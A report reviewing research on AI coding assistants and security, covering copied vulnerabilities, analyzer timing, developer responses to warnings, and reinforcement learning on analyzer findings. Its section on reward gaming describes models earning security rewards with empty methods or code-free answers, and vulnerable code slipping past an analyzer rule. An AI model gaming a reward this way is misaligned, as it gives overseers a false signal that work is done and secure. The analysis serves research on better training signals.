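*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 open-source projects for 13 months. When the agent-written share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the next month was a correction were about 8% higher. Agent-written lines needed more bug fixes than human-written ones, but the difference in security fixes could be due to chance. The study therefore gives clearer evidence that repair work builds up than that vulnerabilities do.

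### How existing flaws spread

Agents may also make a project less secure by copying its existing flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with current models. They removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked an agent to write it again. They used two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one where it did not. They then ran the program on an input known to crash it if the agent's code lacked the check.

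Across 20 such tasks and five models, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, having insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points, while having secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

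Telling the agents to be careful with existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. The models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code. This suggests that a separate review step could catch some flaws that the same model introduces while implementing a feature.

### Whether an analyzer stops the build-up

Repeated revision can make code cleaner if the only task is to remove findings. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* by Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), five open models revised their programs three times using an analyzer's findings. The average share of programs that passed rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, mostly in the first round. But the pass rate came from the same analyzer that produced the findings, and the models didn't have to add new features between repairs.

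Chen and colleagues tested the more realistic case, in which the requests concern features or speed and an analyzer checks each edit. Their Semgrep gate kept serious findings from rising but did not prevent the defects that an independent reviewer looked for. Their other results cast doubt on their suggestion that a passed scan encourages larger changes. The model changed about as many lines with the gate (71,348) as without it (71,998), and the defect rate was slightly higher with a gate that ran only functional tests (22.9%) than with the Semgrep gate (20.8%).

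Some damage is hard to catch by looking for new findings. When the agent in Deng and colleagues' example added a key check for new requests, the 11 old handlers were no less protected than before, so an analyzer that compares the project before and after the edit would report nothing new. To catch the omission, the team would need a rule that every handler must check the key, and the analyzer would have to apply it to the whole project.

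### Every edit or one check at the end

No published study seems to have compared checking after every edit with a single check at the end, using the same agent, analyzer and tasks. Wynter's agents received findings on a finished pull request, with one more pass after the first attempt. YUL checks individual writes, but Sharma and colleagues did not compare this with a later check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) varies the timing, placing verification in the initial instructions, at checkpoints during the work, when the agent tries to finish, or in a final review by another model. But the models in that study check the work themselves, so the results would not settle how often to run a security analyzer.

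Lunghi and colleagues tested line-by-line checking and whole-program revision on single files, using the same analyzer for both. DeepSeek did about equally well with the two methods on RiskyPy, but this is weak evidence about the effect of timing because the methods also used different instructions.

The copying that Sun and colleagues observed is a reason to check early. If the bank's agent has to write six database lookups and the first is vulnerable, it may model the other five on it. A check after the first edit could prevent the copies, whereas a check at the end would leave all six lookups to repair. Wynter's results show that agents can also repair finished changes well, at least when the findings are accurate and the changes are small.

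Early checks can flag problems that an agent would fix in a later edit, because its intermediate edits are often incomplete. A finding about a missing login check may disappear when the agent writes the next file, and responding to it too soon wastes tokens or leads to an unnecessary rewrite. An agent that overcomplies with findings would make this problem worse. As with half-written code, it seems sensible to report injection flaws immediately and hold back findings about missing steps until the change is complete. The final check should also confirm that the requested feature is still there and passes its tests.

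## Do developers act on warnings shown while they code?

Developers fix many of the warnings about the change they are working on, but few of those that arrive later in a separate list. Almost all the evidence for this comes from code that people wrote themselves. When researchers attached warnings to an AI assistant's insecure suggestions, about a third of the warned developers accepted insecure code anyway.

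### What developers do without warnings

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks. One was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, and the other without any AI tool. The researchers told the developers in advance that security would count.

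With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program for the Gmail task in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in 62 minutes without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Every solution to the first task failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate, and every solution to the second lacked the same three protections. Because every solution failed this strict standard, the result can't show whether Copilot made the code somewhat safer or less safe. A common flaw that not every solution shared, using an outdated or unspecified version of the encryption protocol, was about as frequent with Copilot (18 developers) as without it (19).

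Few developers realized that their code was insecure. After each task, they rated whether they had solved it securely, and they disagreed in only 11 of 88 ratings. Only two deliberately brought up security with Copilot. One asked for a security review, received sensible advice and finished the task without following it. Copilot's first draft for the other accepted any certificate, and Copilot corrected this when the developer asked it to double-check.

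Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot fixed the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and the missing name check in 42%, but it did not mention any of the three protections missing from the Gmail programs. Asking for a review takes little effort, but it helps only with flaws that the model detects.

*Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 269 users of next-edit suggestions, the follow-up edits that an assistant proposes elsewhere in the code. About two thirds were professional developers, and a third worked in cybersecurity. Although 81.1% had noticed insecure suggestions, only 12.3% said they explicitly check security, while 57.2% focus on whether the logic is right. Clean-looking code was a reason to accept suggestions for 55.0%. If respondents could give only one answer about what they check, the 12.3%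 figure could be too low, because some who chose logic may also check security.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, offer an explanation for this neglect. They interviewed 15 engineers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, on tasks that did not mention security. They conclude that assistants lead developers to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. A developer who writes a database query by hand has to decide how to insert the customer's name, but one who asks an assistant for a balance lookup describes only what it should do and considers attackers afterwards, if at all. At least 12 of the 14 left security out of their first prompt (the paper gives both 12 and 14), although they had just discussed it in the interview.

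Only two of the 14 participants caught a flaw that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code for updating profiles took the user's ID from the request, so any user could change anyone's profile, the same kind of mistake as the missing ownership check in the bank's balance lookup. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who caught a flaw, though 14 people are too few to rule out a difference. Developers may also take more care at work, and one said he would not have been satisfied with the same code in his job.

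### Findings during the work and findings in a list

If developers now think about security mainly when they review code, a warning shown during review is more likely to be useful. Two sources compare warnings shown while developers work with warnings delivered separately.

The first is the user study of Cheetah, the Android analyzer that searches outward from the code a developer has just edited. Nguyen Quang Do and colleagues asked nine academics and nine professional developers to remove duplicated code from a cookbook app while minimizing data leaks. The app contained 106 leaks, most or all of them planted. Participants spent ten minutes with Cheetah and ten with a batch version, which blocked the editor during each run and then showed all its results at once. The researchers excluded one participant because of a software fault.

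| Task | Analyzer | Median time to fix a leak | Median leaks fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Batch | 63 seconds | 2 |
| | Cheetah | 33.5 seconds | 4 |
| Second | Batch | 54.5 seconds | 3 |
| | Cheetah | 24.5 seconds | 4 |

The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in the number of leaks fixed was not (p = 0.31). Cheetah's speed may not explain the whole effect, because the tool also lists the nearest leaks first. One participant fixed leaks in the order Cheetah gave them, but skipped most of the batch version's first warnings because the data's path through the program was too long. The researchers had told everyone to avoid leaks and supplied functions for removing them, so the study measures how quickly willing developers fix leaks, not whether busy ones respond to warnings at all.

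Facebook's experience with Infer is better evidence on that point. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the company at first ran Infer every night on all its Android code. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 findings to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20% were false alarms, yet the fix rate was "near zero". The team then had Infer analyze each change when a developer submitted it for review and post its findings as comments. The analysis and the false alarm rate were the same, but developers fixed over 70% of the findings.

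Facebook's developers gave two reasons. Acting on a finding from the nightly list meant dropping their current problem and recalling another, whereas during review they already had the code in mind. Findings in the list also often went to someone with no connection to the code, while a comment on a new change goes to the person making it.

This is a before-and-after comparison, not a controlled experiment, and the first rate is based on at most 30 findings. Several things also changed at once. The nightly list covered old code already in use, while the review comments covered only new problems and were visible to colleagues who were about to approve the code. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is too large to ignore.

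Infer's fix rate at Facebook is weaker evidence for checking within seconds. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to analyze a change, and developers fixed most of its findings after that wait. Facebook considered an hour too late, but nobody has shown how much more developers would fix if the wait fell from 15 minutes to five seconds. The fix rate may also not apply to security, since most of Infer's findings concern crashes and similar faults. Facebook uses another analyzer, Zoncolan, to find security flaws in its website code, and sends those findings to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to comment on the change.

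Findings also have some effect outside large companies. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* analyzed the history of more than 50,000 projects and found that code scanning, which shows developers an analyzer's findings, significantly improved security. Alerts and automatic updates for vulnerable libraries did too, but the size of the effect differed greatly among the three.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

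Timing is only one reason developers ignore analyzers. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought analyzers were worth using. False alarms and the way the tools presented warnings were among the things that discouraged them from using analyzers.

Poor presentation can make a correct warning hard to use. Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools -- Or Not* reports on a study in which ten developers used the analyzer Find Security Bugs. The tool offered several ways to repair a flaw but did not explain their advantages and drawbacks, so the developers struggled to choose one. It also listed related warnings separately, even when they had the same cause.

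More specific advice seems to help. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 53 participants in which a cryptography library itself warned about insecure use and, where possible, proposed replacement code. *Listen to Developers!* (Gorski, Acar and colleagues, 2020) describes the benefit of such warnings as established. But a library can warn only about calls to its own functions, so it would not detect a missing ownership check.

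Even good warnings lose their effect if there are too many. This problem, called alert fatigue, is familiar from systems that monitor running software. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that an engineer could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, so an important one could go unnoticed. Engineers could also spend hours investigating a problem that turned out not to exist.

Assistants produce more code per hour, so there will be more warnings if the rate per line stays the same. The number may still be manageable, since Semgrep reported about one new finding per 2,000 lines that agents wrote in the recorded sessions described earlier. The share of false alarms is a bigger concern. Facebook achieved its 70% with an analyzer whose findings it estimated were at least 80% correct. In GPT-4o's code, by contrast, about half of the programs that Semgrep flagged and a third of those that CodeQL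 flagged were secure. Developers who often find nothing wrong after a warning may start to dismiss the rest without looking.

### Warnings about an assistant's suggestions

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) directly tested warnings about AI-generated code in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*. They asked 76 freelance developers to write the part of a program that stores passwords. A secure program stores only a hash, a scrambled version from which an attacker cannot easily recover the password. The researchers divided the developers among four conditions, three of which included an imitation of ChatGPT built to suggest MD5, an old hash function so fast that an attacker can try enormous numbers of passwords against a stolen database.

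The study examined three kinds of help: prompts to consider security, warnings that the assistant's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on storing passwords. All three made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned that the suggestion was insecure still accepted a weak one. They wrongly believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

These warnings were always correct, because the researchers had planted the flaw. An analyzer's warnings include false alarms, so developers might trust them less. But a finding that traces how a visitor's text reaches a database query may be more convincing than a general notice about a hash function.

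How developers respond to warnings limits what even a perfect analyzer could achieve. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 suggestions, CodeQL detected 133 of the 390 insecure ones. If 68% of those warnings led to a successful repair, developers would fix about 90 insecure suggestions and about 300 would remain. This estimate is optimistic because a developer who rejects an insecure suggestion may replace it with other insecure code.

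*The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, randomly assigned 80 freelance developers to four groups of 20 and gave them a similar password task. The researchers simply asked anyone who first stored passwords as plain text to store them securely. They scored each program from 0 to 7.

| Instruction at the start | Developers who first used plain text | Mean score, first version | Mean score, final version |
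|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

A single sentence about security made a large difference, whether or not developers were also instructed to use an AI tool. It also worked when developers saw it only after finishing. Their final versions averaged 5.2 or 3.4, depending on the group, about as good as the first versions from the groups that were told about security from the start. As at Facebook, asking while developers were still responsible for the code seems to have been enough.

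Of the 41 developers who received the late request, 35 submitted a new version, but only 24 of the 41 scored 5 points or more. Some of the others switched to a weak hash function, and six changed nothing because they thought the passwords were already protected. Most of these six had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Both experiments suggest that developers can reject or misapply correct advice because they misunderstand the method they are using. A warning should therefore explain how an attacker would exploit the code, and preferably include a fix.

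The assistants in this study date from 2024, and both experiments concern one well-known task. The experiments used notices that the researchers wrote, not findings from an analyzer. It seems that no researchers have run a randomized trial of an assistant with a built-in analyzer to measure what code developers accept.

### Interruptions and AI-written code

Cheetah's participants, Facebook's developers and the developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed all worked on code written by people. The effects could plausibly be stronger or weaker with AI-generated code.

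The main argument for early warnings is that the developer still remembers the code. Someone who has just accepted 200 lines from an assistant may never have understood them, so there is less to remember. When an agent works in the background, the developer may be busy with something else, and a warning about the agent's edit causes the same interruption that Facebook's developers complained about. But repairs take less effort, because the developer can pass the finding to the assistant instead of working out a solution. A finding that would have taken an hour to fix by hand might then seem worth fixing.

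Interruptions were already a concern with human-written code. Twelve of the 17 participants in Cheetah's study preferred it for writing code, and one complained that waiting for the batch version broke their concentration. Two worried, however, that frequent analysis would slow down their computers on large projects. In an earlier pilot with 11 people, problems with Cheetah's display had distracted participants from their tasks. The researchers then changed the display. For example, a fixed warning now turns grey for one run before it disappears, so the developer can confirm that the repair worked.

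For an agent's edits, it makes sense to send findings to the agent first and show the developer only those it could not resolve or proposes to dismiss. This reduces interruptions, but the developer also sees fewer of the flaws the agent tends to produce. For completions and chat replies, a mark beside the suggestion is less disruptive than a message the developer has to close. A blocking message is easier to justify for rules that are rarely wrong and concern serious flaws.

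### Trust in code that raised no finding

A check could also make developers less careful with the code that passes it, because a green tick would make that code look much safer than it is. How much less careful they should be depends on what the analyzer misses. In the same 1,000 suggestions, CodeQL would flag about 200 and pass 800, of which 257 are insecure. A suggestion has a 39% chance of being insecure before the scan and a 32% chance after passing it. With Semgrep, the chance would fall to 30%.

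The evidence that developers would overestimate such a result is indirect. Most participants in the study by Mousavi and colleagues were confident in insecure code even without a check to reassure them. Lyu and colleagues argue that developers may take a lack of further suggestions to mean that the work is done. They tested four commercial editors in situations where a developer had fixed a flaw in one place but not in others. In 82.5% of 40 tests, the assistant wrongly gave no sign that more work was needed. However, they did not test how people reacted to the assistants' output.

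Whether lost vigilance would cancel out the benefit of warnings depends on how many flaws developers used to catch by reading. Suppose they stop looking for flaws entirely once the team installs CodeQL, and repair 90 of the 390 insecure suggestions because of its warnings. The team is better off if they used to catch 10% by reading, or 39, but worse off if they used to catch 30%, or 117. Only two of the 14 engineers whom Bappy and colleagues observed caught an unstated flaw, which suggests that many teams would lose little if developers stopped looking. But general rules often don't cover the flaws that a careful reader catches, such as a missing ownership check, so those flaws would then go unchecked.

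The wording of the result could reduce this risk. The bank's tool could replace "no problems found" with a message that it had checked the suggestion for SQL injection but not for whether the visitor is allowed to see the account. That would remind the developer to check access, though it would also give them one more line to read.

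## Does the feedback change what the assistant later produces?

A finding can influence later code through the current prompt, a note stored for later sessions, or training. Only training changes the model itself, so its first drafts differ even when the finding isn't in the prompt. Several research teams have trained small models this way. Analyzers reported far fewer problems in the models' code after training, but the gains were much smaller when the code also had to work.

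### Effects within one session

The repair methods described earlier all change the model's input and leave its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged. Lunghi and colleagues point out that their two methods therefore need no access to the weights.

Suppose the bank's assistant receives a finding about the balance lookup and rewrites the query with parameters. If the developer then asks for a transaction search in the same session, the model may well use parameters again, because the finding and the repaired query are still in the context. However, the repair studies scored the flagged code or the finished program, and did not count how often the same flaw appeared in the first draft of the next piece of code.

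The repaired code may influence the assistant for longer than the finding does, because it stays in the project. In the experiment on copied flaws described earlier, agents wrote secure code much less often when similar code in the project lacked a safety check. Each repaired query should therefore give later sessions a better example to copy. This is an inference, since that experiment did not use an analyzer.

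### Notes that outlast the session

A team can write lessons into an instruction file that the assistant reads at the start of every session, such as "use parameterized queries for all database access". It can also keep a searchable collection of past flaws and repairs. The software adds to the prompt the entries that resemble the current request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

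*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such instructions. The researchers had five models complete ten partly written programs, mostly web applications, in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each program made a particular weakness likely. They then repeated the requests with one of three kinds of security text added and compared the findings, which came mostly from CodeQL. The ranges below cover the five models' averages.

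| Text added to the request | Reduction in programs with findings | Reduction in total severity |
|---|---|---|
| An insecure example, with an instruction not to write code like it | 4–23% | 9–34% |
| A fixed list of rules, such as validating all input | 28–43% | 40–50% |
| Security instructions that the model had written itself | 40–54% | 53–69% |

The researchers put this text directly into each request. An instruction file also reaches the model as part of its prompt, so it should have a similar effect, at least early in a session.

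The insecure example helped least, and in JavaScript it raised the number of programs with findings by about 6% on average. A team that simply stored its rejected suggestions would be collecting such examples. Jahromi and colleagues suspect that the flawed code reinforced the pattern it was meant to discourage. Their prompt called the code insecure without explaining why, so a stored finding that describes the flaw and its fix might work better.

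The rules and the self-written instructions removed every SQL injection finding for most models, but they reduced findings about poor input validation by less than half. They also broke some programs. With the list of rules, GPT-5's Python code passed 83% of tests, down from 96% without it, although GPT-4.1's Java code improved slightly. In Kabanov's tests, an instruction to follow best practice had only a small effect on open-source projects. An instruction file is easy to write, but it is unlikely to solve the problem of insecure code.

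Firouzi and Ghafari propose a more selective kind of storage. They noticed that GPT-4o repaired the flawed redirect check described earlier once they mentioned "open redirect risks" or a similar cue. Programs for which the model had criticized its own draft in specific terms were also secure more often than those with only general criticism (64% against 56%), though the specific criticism may simply have come with easier tasks. Their scheme would work as follows:

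1. The software searches its store for guidance that fits the developer's request and adds it to the prompt.
2. The model writes the code, and analyzers and a language model check it.
3. An expert reviews the report. If the expert disagrees with it, for instance because the tools missed a flaw, the expert's explanation becomes a candidate for the store.
4. A second expert has to approve the explanation before the software can use it.

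The store would therefore contain mainly what the automatic checks got wrong, which the analyzer's own findings cannot supply. Each note has a trust weight

*t* = min(1, *t*₀ + *αN* + *βs*)

where *t*₀ is a starting value, *N* is the number of reviewers who approved the note, and *s* is its success rate, meaning how often it has led to code that experts accepted without further changes. The factors *α* and *β* determine how much the last two count. Take *t*₀ = 0.3, *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.4. A new note with two reviewers and a success rate of 0.5 has a weight of 0.7. If a successful use raises *s* to 0.6, the weight rises to 0.74. The software multiplies this weight by the note's relevance to the request, and it ranks experts' notes above general advice from public vulnerability databases.

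Firouzi and Ghafari have not tested the scheme. It would also require experts to review the reports on generated code, although many teams struggle to read the code at all. A mistaken note could spread the same error to every later session, which is one reason for the second reviewer.

### How findings become a training signal

The simplest way to train on findings is fine-tuning. A team collects programs that the analyzer has passed and trains the model further to produce code like them.

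In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a request and a program gives each one a score, called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a reward that combines tests and findings:

*R* = 0.6*F* + 0.4*S*

*F* measures how well the program works and *S* how clean the analyzer's report is. For a simple illustration, let *F* be the share of tests passed, and let *S* be 1 if there are no findings and 0 otherwise. The model writes three versions of the bank's balance lookup:

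| Output | *F* | *S* | Reward | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the visitor's name to the query | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.27 |
| Uses a parameterized query | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| Empty method | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | −1.07 |

The scores in the last column are calculated as in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. Each score is the reward minus the group's average reward (0.67), divided by the standard deviation (0.25). Training makes outputs with a positive score more likely and the others less likely.

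If the model had written only the first and third versions, the vulnerable one would have received the positive score. A model can learn to use parameters this way only if it already does so sometimes.

The reward can also be too high when the analyzer misses a vulnerability. Suppose a fourth version joins the name to the query in a helper function, where the analyzer's rule does not match. It passes the tests and has no findings, so it earns 1.0, the same as the real repair. In a repair loop, such a mistake affects one program, but training on this reward could lead the model to repeat it in others.

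### How models game the reward

The empty method is an example of reward gaming, which means scoring well without doing the task. If the formula's weights were swapped, the empty method would score 0.6 and the working but vulnerable version 0.4.

Partial credit can have the same effect. Small models fail most tests at first, so Sijwali and Saha reward intermediate steps. *F* is 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1 as it passes tests. A program that runs and does nothing therefore earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 for security = 0.64, which is more than the 0.6 for a program that passes every test but has the lowest possible security score. Sijwali and Saha do not report that their model exploited this partial credit.

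Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) did run into the problem in *PurpCode*. Their models learned that an answer without code is always "secure". The researchers then changed the reward for security tasks so that an answer gets the full 1.0 only if it contains code and the code has no findings. Vulnerable code gets 0. A refusal without code gets 0.8, because the model also has to refuse malicious requests. In principle, a model would do better to refuse whenever its code had less than an 80% chance of passing the analyzer. That doesn't seem to have happened, probably because the training also penalized needless refusals. After training, the 14-billion-parameter version answered 97% of a set of harmless coding requests with code that had no findings, up from 84%.

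Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, present a method called SecCoderX that discourages empty answers more strongly. It compares each answer with the one the model gave before training:

*r* = *f* + *v* + *l* + *v* · *l* · (1 + *a*)

- *f* is 1 if the answer has the right format.
- *v* is 2 if the code is judged secure and 0 otherwise.
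- *l* is 1 if the code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than before, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for larger changes.
- *a* measures how similar the structure of the two versions is, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the balance lookup is part of a longer class. A repaired version with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. The unchanged vulnerable version scores 2, and an empty answer scores −3.

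The length limit can also penalize good repairs. The vulnerable lookup at the beginning of this report has three lines, and the parameterized version is 67% longer, with five. If those lines were the whole answer, the repair's reward would be −6.2, lower than the empty answer's. In longer programs, two extra lines make little difference.

### Results of PurpCode, SecCoderX and SecureCodeRL

The three projects differ in who judges security during training and in how they protect functionality.

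| | PurpCode | SecCoderX | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security judge in training | CodeGuru, Amazon's analyzer | A model trained to detect vulnerabilities | Bandit |
| Protection for functionality | Tests on separate coding tasks | Similarity to the model's earlier code | Tests on the same tasks |
| Data for reinforcement learning | About 143,000 requests | 24,000 requests | Programming-competition problems |
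| Model size (parameters) | 14 and 32 billion | 3 to 7 billion | 1.3 billion |

PurpCode begins with fine-tuning. It gives the model the security rules that fit each request, samples eight answers and keeps one that passes the checks. The model learns from these examples to go through the relevant rules before writing code. Reinforcement learning alone had not worked because, without fine-tuning, the model rarely reasoned well enough about security to earn useful rewards. To make the analyzer, CodeGuru, fast enough for the reinforcement learning stage, PurpCode packs many answers into a single scan, as if they were one project. This lets CodeGuru check thousands of answers in under a minute.

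These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter version:

| Benchmark | Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, secure code | CodeGuru, as in training | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec, secure code | CodeQL | 39.6% | 98.4% |
| CWEval (Python), working and secure | Tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+, working code | Tests | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| MBPP+, working code | Tests | 68.5% | 66.4% |

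The model scored almost perfectly on CodeLMSec but hardly improved on CWEval, where the code also has to work. All the published CWEval scores for Python are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks, so the gain may amount to a single program. The gain was possibly this small because PurpCode's security tasks had no tests, so code without findings earned the full reward even if it did not work.

CodeLMSec scores can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder, an older method, to the same model, the CodeLMSec score rose to 97.9%, but the CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%. The model also answered only 26% of the harmless requests in a test for needless refusals.

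Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and used it as the judge instead of an analyzer. They argue that analyzers cover too few weaknesses, are too slow to check thousands of answers per training step, and often need code that compiles. They told the model which weakness to look for in each answer. Across four test collections, its precision averaged 59% and its recall 81%, so about four in ten of its alarms were wrong.

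Their main measure is the effective safety rate, which counts each secure program in proportion to how well it works. On CWEval, SecCoderX had these effects:

| Model | Secure | Works | Effective safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5% → 44.9% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.8% → 42.0% | 59.1% → 56.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2% → 56.1% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

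Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% in the effective safety rate. This figure includes a second benchmark, on which a language model judged whether the code worked. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average over both benchmarks rose 3.4 percentage points, from 32.5% to 35.8%. The security part of the reward seems to have caused most of this gain, since the average was 2.6 points lower without it. General coding ability did not decline, as all three models solved 2 to 3 percentage points more of the HumanEval+ tasks.

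SecureCodeRL provides no evidence about security. Sijwali and Saha call it a pilot study and tested each version of the model on only 20 problems. Bandit reported nothing in any of the programs, before or after training, so the security term could not distinguish between them. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 problems, up from 9 before training, and passed at least one test on one problem. Two other versions wrote valid Python less often than before.

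Some of those programs may have had no findings only because Bandit cannot analyze code that does not parse. In the researchers' preliminary comparison of three larger models, StarCoder2 had the lowest share of valid code (20%) and the highest share of programs without security findings (99.7%).

### Gains under hidden tests

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether such gains hold under an oracle that training did not use. They trained two small Qwen models with three different security rewards, one from static analysis, one from a model that scores code security, and one from their own system, FALCON. A language model in FALCON writes scripts that attack the program. FALCON runs these scripts in isolation and checks for harmful behaviour, such as executing a command that should not have run. During training,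 it withholds the security reward only if fixed rules detect such behaviour.

All the models got better at earning the reward they were trained on. But on hidden tests of functionality and security, those trained with static analysis or the scoring model did worse than those trained with FALCON. Combining FALCON with either of the other rewards worked better than using one reward alone, so the analyzer's findings were still useful.

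The same researchers compared four kinds of feedback in a repair loop, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini revised its CWEval programs over five rounds, and the researchers estimated the improvement separately for each kind of feedback. The next table gives these estimates in percentage points.

| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own measure | Improvement on hidden tests |
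|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model writing attacks and expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

CodeQL's findings led to a small but real improvement. This is more encouraging than the earlier results with Semgrep and Bandit, although the models and tasks were different. The language model's verdict on the code was less reliable than CodeQL's findings, because programs passed its review without becoming safer. Le and colleagues developed FALCON, so an independent comparison would be valuable, although the hidden tests came from an existing benchmark.

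### Fine-tuning and model editing

Jahromi and colleagues also fine-tuned four of their five models. For each programming language, they wrote 54 secure examples and checked with CodeQL that they had no findings. Fine-tuning reduced the number of programs with findings by 63% to 68% and their total severity by 76% to 83%, more than any of the prompts did.

However, the test was easy because the 54 examples were secure solutions to the same ten scenarios that the researchers used for evaluation, and CodeQL was the main tool for assessing both the examples and the model's output. The experiment shows that a model can learn a few specific repairs from very little data. That could help a bank whose assistant keeps making the same ten mistakes, but the results provide little evidence about other flaws.

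The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through OpenAI's and Google's services. Customers can therefore fine-tune some hosted models, though often not the newest, without access to the weights. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 when the researchers last checked in November 2026.

Model editing is a faster alternative that changes a small part of the weights directly. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues used 710 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, covering nine types of weakness, to edit six models. They then tested the models on those nine types and on 17 others, with CodeQL as the judge, and measured general coding ability with HumanEval. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show the trade-off between two of the editing methods:

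| Version | Secure, types in the training data | Secure, other types | HumanEval tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 53.6% | 38.1% |
| Edited with UltraEdit | 73.5% | 53.7% | 38.9% |
| Edited with DINM | 79.2% | 60.6% | 24.0% |

UltraEdit preserved the model's coding ability, but its security gain did not carry over to other types of weakness. DINM's gain did, but the model's ability to solve ordinary tasks fell by more than a third. The pattern varied between models. For example, CodeGen-6B improved most on unfamiliar weaknesses with UltraEdit, but solved far fewer HumanEval tasks.

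To limit this damage, Sun and colleagues developed SafeEdit, which follows UltraEdit with further training on ordinary programming. With SafeEdit, eight models solved 12 to 16 percentage points more HumanEval tasks than with UltraEdit alone and kept most of the security gain. They also report that SafeEdit increased the share of code that was both correct and secure on another benchmark.

UltraEdit takes less than two minutes even for a model with 8 billion parameters. A team that runs its own model could in principle update it every night with the day's findings and repairs. But the researchers found that edits did more damage to general coding ability when they accumulated, so the team would have to retest the model after each update.

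### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Some products already learn from their users, mainly from whether developers accept a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains Tab, the model that suggests edits in its code editor. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting model to September 2025. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

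Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If developers accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

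The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to suggest further edits elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues do not mention security. Since developers often miss flaws, a vulnerable balance lookup that works probably gets about the same reward as a safe one.

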